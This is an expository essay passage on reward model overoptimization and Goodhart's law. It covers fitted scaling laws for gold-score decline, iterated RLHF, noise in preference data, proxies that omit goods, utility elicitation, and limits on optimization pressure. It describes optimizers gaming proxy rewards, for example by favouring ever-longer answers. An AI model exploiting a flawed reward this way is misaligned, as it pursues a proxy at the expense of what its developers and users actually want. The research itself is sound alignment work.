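
Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimized against a reward model. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 series language models against those reward models and tracked the gold score.

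The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the trained reward model's own score kept climbing. Measuring the gain R in standard deviations of the gold score, they fitted

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they wear off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" acknowledges that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

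The household that bought cheap food similarly gained at first and then lost as it bought more. In the language-model experiments, β reflects how fast the reward model's errors of every kind, including errors about curvature, start to matter as the answers move away from the status quo, so it isn't the curvature of anyone's preferences.

### What small distances say about β

Data from small d determine α fairly well but β poorly, because β enters through d². Choices near the status quo reveal little about curvature for the same reason. Suppose α is 1 and β is either 0.2 or 0.1. With best-of-two selection, d is 0.44, and the gains are 0.40 and 0.42 respectively. A four percent error in α would hide this difference. But the gold score peaks when the reward model picks from about 1,400 answers if β is 0.2, and from about 200 billion if β is 0.1.

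Gao and his co-authors tested one prediction beyond the data they had first seen. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then held at n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. That increase in n raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test is good evidence for the formula over a distance about 30 percent greater than the one it came from.

The formula itself is also in doubt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The version with log d fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The table shows two such curves, with coefficients that make them agree at d = 1 and d = 2.

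| d | KL (nats) | d(1 − 0.2d) | d(0.8 − 0.289 log d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 100 | −10 | 1.36 |

The curves differ by at most 0.03 between d = 1 and d = 2. A developer who trusted the quadratic would stop at about 6 nats, while one who trusted the logarithm would continue to about 35.

### Extremal Goodhart

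Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several reasons this happens. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest measurements also selects for positive noise. In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal was observed only in ordinary conditions, and selection pushes the world into a region where that relationship no longer holds.

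Simple independent noise can't explain why gold scores fall. If a reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both were normally distributed, each extra point of score would add half a point of gold on average, so gold scores would keep rising. Gao and his co-authors therefore attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model then keeps giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length has stopped helping.

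Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart, and both have appeared in the household example. In the first, the model is too simple but still fits the observed region, as a low-degree polynomial does when the higher-order terms are small there. The weighted sum is an example. In the second, the regime changes, so even a correct description of the observed region fails elsewhere, as when σ is 2 near the status quo and 0.5 once heating gets scarce.

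Using a gold model limits what these experiments can show about people. Gao and his co-authors mention that reward models may resemble each other in ways they don't resemble people. The design also leaves out any gap between what judges choose and what they want.

### More comparisons, and fresh ones

The experiments of 2022 showed that more comparisons help, but gave no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, and a share p of those answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in standard deviations can't exceed the smaller of

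√(2K) and √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The data are limited because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. Even the best of that many draws from a bell curve is only a limited distance above average. K should therefore grow roughly as log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each reward model, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The peak gain grew linearly with √log M, which explained 95 to 99 percent of its variation. √log M rises by only 40 percent from the smallest dataset to the largest. The result held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

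This is strong evidence that adding more comparisons of the same kind extends the distance only slightly. But the theory doesn't explain why gold scores fall. In the theory, comparisons carry no information about answers outside the dataset, so the best possible reward model rates all of those answers as average, and excessive optimization is useless but harmless. Real reward models extrapolate from the answers they were trained on, and further optimization does harm when they extrapolate wrongly.

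Developers can also collect new comparisons between answers from the trained model, which moves the data to the new status quo. Gao and his co-authors predicted that splitting a distance d into k such rounds would add β · d · log k to the gold score. They assumed that each round starts where the last one stopped and that α and β stay the same.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of RLHF, using small language models and a gold reward model. After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, the methods that retrained the original language model each time kept the score positive even at high KL divergence. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together gave the best results. Most of the improvement came in the first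 three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Fresh comparisons clearly help. The formula that predicts how much they help assumes that each round continues from the previous round's system, but this worked badly because systems that had overoptimized once seldom recovered. The formula therefore doesn't describe the procedure that worked best.

The 200 nats in this experiment are far more than the 10 or so that OpenAI reported reaching with reinforcement learning, in tasks such as summarization, before true quality began to fall. The safe distance in one system therefore does not reliably predict the safe distance in another. Even within one system, reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same improvement.

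### Noise that looks like curvature

The Bradley-Terry model converts choice frequencies into reward gaps by assuming that judges are equally reliable in every comparison. Suppose they prefer a 200-word answer to a 100-word one 73 percent of the time, and a 300-word answer to the 200-word one 62 percent of the time. The fitted gaps are 1 and 0.5, so the value of length seems to level off. But both gaps could be 1 if longer answers are harder to judge and the second comparison is twice as noisy. The two explanations fit equally well but imply different values for a 1,000-word answer.

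*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that when noise varies between prompts, choices identify only the reward gap divided by the size of the noise. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the noise vary between answers, so each answer has an average reward r and normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The chance of picking A over B depends on the gap in r divided by the combined noise, as in the random-utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' answers. Multiplying every r and s by the same number, or adding a constant to every r, changes no probability. Fang, Han and colleagues prove that comparisons therefore can't determine the level of the rewards or the common scale of reward and noise.

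An answer may appear in only one comparison, as in the data of Aouad and his co-authors. The reward model then has to estimate from similar answers how much of a weak preference comes from noise. This is a greater practical difficulty than a common scale, which wouldn't matter much by itself because it affects neither the ranking of answers nor the shape of the reward.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) considers judges whose attention differs from pair to pair. Any rewards that agree with the majority in every pair can then fit the choice frequencies perfectly if the attention levels are chosen to match, so the frequencies identify which answer is better but not by how much.

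A method that used only majorities, like the one in the theorem of Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, would still get the ranking right. But the Bradley-Terry model uses the frequencies, and it can get even the ranking wrong. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. With one choice of numbers, judges prefer A to B 52.5 percent of the time, A to C also 52.5 percent, and B to C 62 percent, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks above A even though the majority was right in every comparison.

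There is some evidence of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing examined 15,001 votes on 32 models and rejected the hypothesis that a single score per model explains them (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and it could also come from pooling votes across different prompts and voters.

In a laboratory task with 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about this, so recording response times could help recover some of the missing information. However, judging angles is much simpler than judging essays.

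Fang and his co-authors propose asking judges absolute questions as well as comparisons. Judges say whether an answer clears a low threshold, such as "acceptable", and a high one, such as "good". Suppose these thresholds are at rewards of 0 and 1, and 84 percent of judges call an answer acceptable while 50 percent call it good. The reward must be 1, because half the judgments fall on each side of that threshold. The 84 percent figure puts the low threshold one standard deviation below the reward, so s is 1. If 98 percent had called the answer acceptable, the reward would still be 1 but s would be about 0.5.

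Two thresholds are thus enough to separate reward from noise, and the method produced better reward models than competing methods on four datasets in which judges often disagreed. In those tests, though, other reward models and language models supplied the absolute labels, and the thresholds were based on the spread of existing scores. The proof also covers only answers like those in the data. Anchors could show whether the value of length levels off between 100 and 300 words, but to estimate the value of the 1,000-word answer, someone still has to judge answers of about that length.

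### When a good is missing

A reward can also fail because it leaves out something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. An optimizer maximizes a proxy value function that depends on only some of the attributes. They prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the optimizer could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

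Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. If it maximizes a proxy equal to revenue plus engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, it ends with 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, and the total falls to 14.1.

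Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when lowering the minimum of an omitted attribute far enough can make the eventual loss arbitrarily large. This happens if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of states that provide at least that utility and that the available resources allow, ignoring the attributes' minimums, is compact (closed and bounded).

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because the actual minimum may not be low enough to cause any loss. In his example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. The optimizer ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if people started with 3 units of each but a gain if they started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases. The condition is also too strong because it rules out any value function with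 a lower limit, and proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state has at least one omitted good above its minimum, so optimizing the proxy can't reach the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted good is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than today, so optimizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they were.

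Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, so relabelling the utility numbers doesn't affect it. Compactness can fail after such a relabelling, which is a good reason to prefer Neth's condition. But whether Actual Balance holds depends on curvature. Suppose the household's optimizer ignores heating and spends the budget of 1.1 on 11 units of food. If the true σ is 0.5 or 1, the household's value falls from 1 to 0, as Actual Balance implies. If σ is 2, it rises to 2.75, close to the 3.03 achievable by optimizing the correct function, so Minimal Balance holds but Actual Balance doesn't. The harm from omitting a good depends on how well other goods can replace it entirely, and everyday choices provide little evidence of this.

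### When every good is on the list

Neth also remarks that a proxy might cover the same features as true utility but have a simpler form, such as an unweighted sum used in place of a weighted one because nobody knows the weights. Curvature causes a worse version of this problem, because a proxy whose weights are exactly right at the status quo can still have an extreme optimum.

Suppose people care about ten goods and have one unit of each, every unit costs 1, and the true value is the geometric mean of the quantities. At the status quo they would trade any good for any other one for one, and a sum with equal weights reproduces those rates. Now one good becomes one percent cheaper, and the budget falls to 9.99, which is just enough to afford the original bundle. An optimizer that maximizes the sum, like the one in the household example, spends the whole budget on the cheaper good, buying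 10.1 units of it and none of the other nine. This raises the sum from 10 to 10.1 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem in which goods omitted from the proxy go to their minimum. In this example, nine goods go to their minimum even though the proxy includes all of them with the right weights. Adding an eleventh good to the list would only raise the number of goods driven to zero from nine to ten.

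A weighted sum does no such damage if the difficulty of increasing each attribute rises fast enough. In the recommendation example the true value is itself a sum, and an optimizer that received all four attributes would choose 5 of each, because raising any one of them further uses up more and more of the limit. A designer who relies on this has to know how much of the limit untried allocations would use. If a new technology makes one attribute easy to produce in any quantity, an optimizer using the same sum will put almost everything into that attribute, even though the result was balanced before.

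## Asking about distant allocations, and choosing when curvature is unknown

A designer can't observe choices between allocations that nobody has had, but can ask people about them. Few people could say outright how much food would make up for losing most of their heating. Decision analysts, who help clients estimate their value functions, therefore ask a series of easier questions that lead to distant allocations.

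### A curve built from small steps

Suppose an analyst asks the household how much food it would need, with 0.9 units of heating, to be as well off as with one unit of each. Call the answer x₁. The next question is how much food with 0.9 units of heating would be as good as x₁ with a full unit of heating. That answer is x₂, and the analyst continues in the same way. If the household's value is a sum f(x) + g(y), perhaps after relabelling, then

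f(x₁) − f(1) = g(1) − g(0.9) = f(x₂) − f(x₁) = …

Each step adds as much value as the last tenth of a unit of heating. The amounts 1, x₁, x₂, … form a standard sequence, a tool from conjoint measurement, which is the theory of measuring several attributes from how people rank combinations of them.

| σ | x₁ | x₄ | x₈ | x₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.80 | 9.00 | no amount is enough |
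| 1 | 1.111 | 1.52 | 2.32 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 1.105 | 1.45 | 1.99 | 2.14 |
| Infinite | 1.100 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.90 |

The first answers differ by about two percent, but by the eighth step the household with σ = 0.5 needs more than four times as much food as the one with σ = 2. Each question involves giving up at most a tenth of a unit of heating.

This sequence shows how fast the value of extra food falls, but not how fast the value of heating rises as heating gets scarce. To measure that, the analyst needs another sequence that steps heating down towards zero. Surveys of willingness to pay for nature had the same gap, since they covered a wide range of incomes but not of amounts of nature.

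In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) built such sequences for years of life. Participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and compared two operations. Under one disease, the common operation gave five more years of life and the new one gave two. Under the other, the common operation gave six years, and participants stated how many years the new one would have to give to make the operations equally good. Their answer replaced the six years in the next question. The probability of each disease stays the same across questions and cancels, so nobody has to know it.

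The average answers of the 41 people in the final analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps get longer, so each extra year is worth less. This was much clearer at the far end, where 20 people made their last step longer than the one before and only two made it shorter. At the near end, 17 people made their second step longer than their first and nine made it shorter. Wakker and Deneffe had chosen long time spans because utility is almost linear over short ones.

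A CRRA function fitted to the averages of 6, 17.0 and 31.5 years has a γ of about 0.35, not far from the 0.26 that Bostrom used for years of life. But the sequence ends at 31.5 years, and Bostrom's argument depends on the value of 1,400 years.

### Errors along the chain

Each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. Wakker and Deneffe note that if the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth value is about three times the error in the first, because the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of steps.

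Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, finds that the middle of the chain is the least certain part. The two results are compatible. Blavatskyy sets the utility of the first point to 0 and that of the last to 1, which leaves no error at either end. With n steps, the variance of the utility at point i is then proportional to

i(1 − i/n).

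In an eight-step chain, the error halfway along is about 1.4 times that of a single answer.

In the household example, suppose a typical error is a sixth of a step in value. If σ is 0.5, the first answer will usually lie between 1.10 and 1.15, a range that includes the correct answers for σ = 1 and σ = 2. The eighth answer will usually lie between about 6 and 17. Although that range is wide, a household with σ = 1 would give an eighth answer between 2.2 and 2.4, so the analyst can easily tell the two households apart. Over a long chain, the effect of curvature grows faster than the random error.

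Systematic errors are a bigger problem. A household with σ = 2 that overstates every answer by two percent reaches 2.29 at the eighth step, almost the same value as a household with σ = 1 that answers accurately.

Blavatskyy lists experiments that used this method with at most six steps. For analysts who want many points, he recommends two long steps, then questions that repeatedly halve the intervals. This gives a smaller total error if chained questions are the hardest to answer accurately. But when only two steps cover the whole range, people have to compare very different allocations, which the small steps were meant to avoid.

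### The assumption of separability

The chain works only if a tenth of a unit of heating is worth the same number of food steps however much food the household has. The analyst can test this by rebuilding the sequence with different heating levels, chosen so that the first step is the same. If value is additive, all the later steps will match too.

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2011), in *Utility Independence of Multiattribute Utility Theory is Equivalent to Standard Sequence Invariance*, study a weaker condition for health. Two sequences of life years, one in good health and one in poor health, must agree throughout if their first two values agree. Together with a condition on the ranking of lifespans, this is equivalent to a utility of the form

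U(Q, T) = f(Q) · V(T) + g(Q),

where Q is the state of health, T is years of life and f is positive. The curve V then has the same shape in every state of health, so the analyst has to trace it only once.

Asking people directly whether their preferences over lifespans depend on health tends to overstate independence, because people simplify the task by ignoring whatever is the same in both options. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest using one state of health for the sequence and another for the fixed outcomes that measure its steps, so that the options have less in common.

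Every CES function passes the household's test. The household whose σ drops from 2 to 0.5 once heating gets scarce fails it, because no relabelling can turn its value function into a sum. When the questions include less heating, its steps start to lengthen at a smaller amount of food. An analyst who ran only one chain would attribute the lengthening to food alone and get the wrong curve. Running a second chain with a different amount of heating would reveal the disagreement, if the answers were accurate enough.

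### Fitting a curve to the answers

An analyst who has a few points on the curve still has to estimate the rest, usually by fitting a formula with one or two parameters, such as a power function. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, use a Gaussian process instead. It treats the utility function as a simple average curve plus random deviations, and assumes that deviations at nearby amounts are similar. The fitted curve passes through every point if the answers are consistent, and the method also gives a range of uncertainty, which widens between points.

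In one simulation, the true utility of an amount x between 0 and 100,000 was proportional to x^0.7 and ran from 0 to 1. An exponential formula fitted to four points had a typical error of 0.024. Fitting it to seven points didn't reduce the error, because no exponential curve has the right shape. The Gaussian process had an error of 0.0013 with four points and 0.0005 with seven, even though Gu and colleagues had deliberately given it the wrong average curve, √x.

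The advantage was smaller with real answers. In data from 48 people who compared gambles, the typical error for losses was 0.030 with the Gaussian process, 0.031 with straight lines between the points and 0.039 with a power function. Human inconsistency probably accounts for much of the remaining error. The method also did well on students' ratings of courses with three attributes, and it doesn't require the attributes to be separable.

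All these tests used points inside the range people were asked about. Far outside it, deviations from the analyst's chosen average curve are unrelated to the data, so the prediction returns to that curve. For example, a Gaussian process with √x as its average curve extrapolates as a square root. The method is a good way to avoid assuming a formula between the answers, but predictions beyond them still depend on one.

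### Answers made up on the spot

A more basic objection is that people may have no preferences about unfamiliar extremes until someone asks. Gu and colleagues acknowledge research indicating that people construct preferences while answering, often inconsistently. People's answers would then depend on the wording of the question as much as on what they value.

Wakker and Deneffe's participants provide some evidence for this. Each person's four steps have equal value by construction, so a quarter chance of the longest lifespan and a three-quarters chance of six years should be as good as x₁ for certain. When 20 participants stated the chance of the longest lifespan that would make the gamble as good as x₁, the average was 54 percent instead of 25. A curve fitted to those answers would bend far more than one fitted to the chain. Wakker and Deneffe attribute much of the gap to how people distort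 probabilities, which the chain avoids.

People can also be insensitive to scope, meaning that their answers hardly change with the amount at stake. In a survey from the early 1990s, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. An analyst who took these answers literally would infer strong curvature, with birds beyond the first 2,000 adding almost no value, but the respondents may not have taken in the number.

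The standard reply is that inconsistency is a reason to ask more questions. Wakker and Deneffe intend their method for advising a client. The analyst asks overlapping questions, shows the client where the answers conflict and lets the client revise them. On this view, a preference that someone constructs carefully and still holds after seeing its implications is good enough to act on, whether or not it existed before the analyst asked.

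This is persuasive for a client with a decision to make and time to think, but consistent answers can also come from a shortcut. Sixteen of 81 participants added the same number at every step of the chain. Their answers pass every cross-check and imply zero curvature, which is the most dangerous value to infer wrongly when an optimizer will act on it. Some of these participants may have valued every year equally, but consistency checks can't distinguish them from those who wanted an easy rule.

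### New questions along the way

An optimizer that moves gradually doesn't need the whole curve in advance. Suppose food again costs a tenth of what heating does, so the household should stop where its MRS is 0.1. The optimizer can raise the ratio of food to heating by half, measure the household's MRS at the new allocation, and repeat as long as the MRS is above 0.1.

If σ is 0.5, the MRS is 0.44 at a ratio of 1.5, 0.20 at 2.25 and 0.09 at 3.375, where the optimizer stops after three steps. The household's value there is 1.269, against a maximum of 1.270. One more step would lower it only to 1.22. If σ is 2, the optimizer stops after 12 steps.

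With the measurement error assumed earlier, each stop takes about 25 measurements for a standard error of 0.1, so the whole search takes 75 if σ is 0.5 and 300 if σ is 2. Predicting the MRS equally well from ten half-ranges away took almost a million measurements when the log MRS could be quadratic. The search needs fewer because it measures tradeoff rates, which are easy to estimate, at each new status quo. Moving the status quo in stages also weakens the objection about constructed preferences, since the household has already lived at a ratio of 2.25 before it has to judge 3.375.

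Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, recommend something similar for AI systems. A designer could give feedback while watching the system act, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. They leave open when these methods would prevent a catastrophe.

The approach requires small, reversible steps. Jones's planner can't run an AI that might kill everyone and ask people about the tradeoff afterward. Tastes may also change along the way. A household that has grown used to a cold house may report a lower value for heating than it would have at the start, and someone has to decide which answer counts. The optimizer must also wait for the answers, which slows it down and may be hard to enforce.

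### Averages and worst cases

Sometimes the optimizer must choose an allocation before it can learn σ. Suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, and the optimizer must pick one of three allocations, each of which is best for one of these values. The table gives the household's value for each allocation under each σ, with all three value functions scaled to 1 at the status quo.

| Ratio of food to heating | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Average | Worst case |
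|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 1.27 | 1.49 | 1.61 | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 2.38 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.03 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

An optimizer picks a ratio of 10 if it maximizes the average and 3.16 if it maximizes the worst case. If every ratio is available, the average is highest at about 13, where the household is worse off than at the status quo if σ is 0.5. Maximizing the average therefore means accepting a one in three chance of doing harm. Learning σ before choosing would raise the average to 2.01, and the increase measures the value of that information.

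The lowest σ on the list always gives the worst case, because a lower σ reduces the value of every unequal allocation. This rule doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a lower limit on σ, which would have to come from shape restrictions like those for demand curves. If σ could be as low as 0.1, the optimizer would choose a ratio of only 1.26. If the goods might be useful only in fixed proportions, it would stay at the status quo and gain nothing from cheap food.

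Another problem with averaging is that the rankings don't determine the numbers being averaged. If V is the household's value, V² and 2 − 1/V² rank all allocations the same way V does and also equal 1 at the status quo.

| What the optimizer averages | Ratio 3.16 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.41 | 10 |
| V² | 2.14 | 3.23 | 3.40 | 100 |
| 2 − 1/V² | 1.51 | 1.50 | −6.87 | 3.16 |
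| V, rescaled to 0 at the status quo and 1 at its own maximum | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.66 | 3.16 |

Any of the three allocations can rank first. The household's choices between gambles could help the analyst decide between the first three rows, because these express different attitudes to risk. The analyst can't use those choices to decide between the first row and the last, because the last row only stretches and shifts V by a different amount for each σ. This changes how much each σ counts in the average, but it doesn't change the choices the household would make under any given σ.

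The worst-case rule is less sensitive, because applying the same increasing function to all three columns never changes which allocation has the highest minimum. But it still compares values across different functions, so it also relies on treating the status quo as equally good under all of them.

### When averaging is right

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that maximizing the average is the correct policy under uncertainty, and that extreme results are alarming only because the average leaves out something we know. In his example, a robot can stand in a left square, a right square or the one between them. It assigns 50.1 percent probability to being rewarded for each turn on the left and 49.9 percent to being rewarded for each turn on the right, so it goes left and stays there forever.

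Moving back and forth would waste turns in the middle, so it makes sense for the robot to pick one side and stay there, even when the difference in probability is tiny. Someone who cared only about the right square would agree to this if they didn't yet know which side the robot would find more probable.

The result changes if returns diminish even slightly. Suppose another turn in a square is worth 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there. With any discounting of the future, the robot now keeps returning to both squares, whatever probabilities it assigns to the two rewards. Armstrong thinks people fear extreme optimization partly because they know their values have diminishing returns, while the reward functions in their examples are linear.

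He gives four conditions under which averaging shouldn't cause undue worry:

- The optimizer averages over the candidate functions instead of maximizing the most probable one.
- The ideal function is among the candidates, and its probability isn't unduly low.
- The candidates are on comparable scales.
- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the learning process includes them explicitly.

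The argument is sound given its conditions, and the household example supports it. Maximizing an average of the three curved functions never eliminates all the heating, whereas maximizing the weighted sum did. But the last condition requires the optimizer to know how returns diminish at allocations nobody has tried, which data from near the status quo can't show. A reader commenting on *When Goodharting is optimal* points out that using the wrong rate can cause milder versions of the same problem.

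The same reader worries that candidates with slowly diminishing returns will dominate the average, and in the household example they do. If the optimizer also gives the weighted sum a probability of 13 percent and divides the rest equally among the three values of σ, the best of the three ratios rises from 10 to 100. Data from near the status quo would have to be very precise to push the weighted sum's probability below 13 percent.

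Armstrong responds by rescaling the candidates so that none dominates. Another comment in the discussion explains that rescaling has the same effect on the chosen policy as changing the probabilities. In the last row of the table of scales, for example, it is equivalent to raising the probability of σ = 0.5 from 33 to 67 percent and giving σ = 2 a probability of 9 percent. That may be a sensible precaution, but the term "normalization" obscures the fact that it is a judgment about which mistakes to avoid.

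Armstrong considers the condition on the ideal function's probability the hardest to meet. Learning methods usually favour simple functions, and a σ that changes when heating gets scarce takes more parameters to describe than a constant one. If both fit the data, the simpler function gets the higher probability, and more data from the same range won't correct this. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, adds that the argument covers only an optimizer that can't learn more about the true function. If it can, learning more is almost always better than maximizing the current average, and Armstrong agrees.

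### Limiting the optimizer

A designer without a trustworthy list of candidates can restrict how far the optimizer goes. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work even when the objective is badly incomplete. In their model, a very capable agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward. That reward contains limited information about what the designer wants. They compare the result with the contemporary value, which is the best average outcome of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A catastrophe is an outcome below a threshold between this value and the much lower value from optimizing an arbitrary reward.

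They first show how much information a safe proxy needs. If V is the threshold, q is the average value from optimizing the best arbitrary reward plus half its standard deviation, and p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))].

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3. If p is one in a billion, the designer has to supply 2.3 billion bits. A judgment between two answers provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

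The bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. This is too pessimistic for goods like food and heating. If the household's function is CES, and today's tradeoff rate is known, a single number determines the function's value at every mix. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to agents that generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. That is closer to the problem of curvature, where an agent can know one region well but know little about a distant one. The bound doesn't apply if a defensible shape restriction links the regions.

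Their result on limited capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that chooses probabilities P over policies to maximize

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀).

P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows P₀, and as λ rises it moves further from P₀ in pursuit of proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give an average outcome above the contemporary value, and therefore above the threshold for catastrophe. The result requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. Without such a difference, the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them.

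The reason is similar to why a small step towards food was an improvement under all four of the household's functions. When λ is small, the gain is roughly λ times the covariance between proxy reward and true value across the starting policies. This is positive even if the proxy is right only slightly more often than wrong. As λ grows, the gain depends on how the proxy and the true value compare far from P₀, and a small amount of information can't guarantee anything there.

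The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, which is less than its name suggests. The designer's proxy may not be suitable, and the gain from one that is may be tiny. The guarantee also concerns averages, so individual outcomes can still be bad.

A limit on the household's optimizer illustrates the downside of such caution. Suppose the optimizer maximizes the weighted sum but may not raise the ratio of food to heating above 2. It chooses the highest ratio allowed, buying 1.83 units of food and 0.92 of heating.

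| True σ | Value with a limit of 2 | Best possible value | Value with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.74 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 3.03 | 2.75 |

The limit turns a disastrous objective into a useful one for most values of σ, and the household can't lose more than 8 percent under any of them. But if σ is 2, the household gives up most of the possible gain. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which is greatest for the things people most want from a very capable system, such as treatments nobody knows how to find.

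Choosing the limit also requires some knowledge of curvature. A limit of 10 would be ideal if σ were 1, but it would give up part of the gain if σ were 2, achieve nothing if σ were 0.5, and do harm if σ were lower. Developers of language models face the same choice when they penalize distance from the original model or stop training early. They can look for the point where true quality starts to fall, but the experiments on reward models showed that this point differs greatly between systems.
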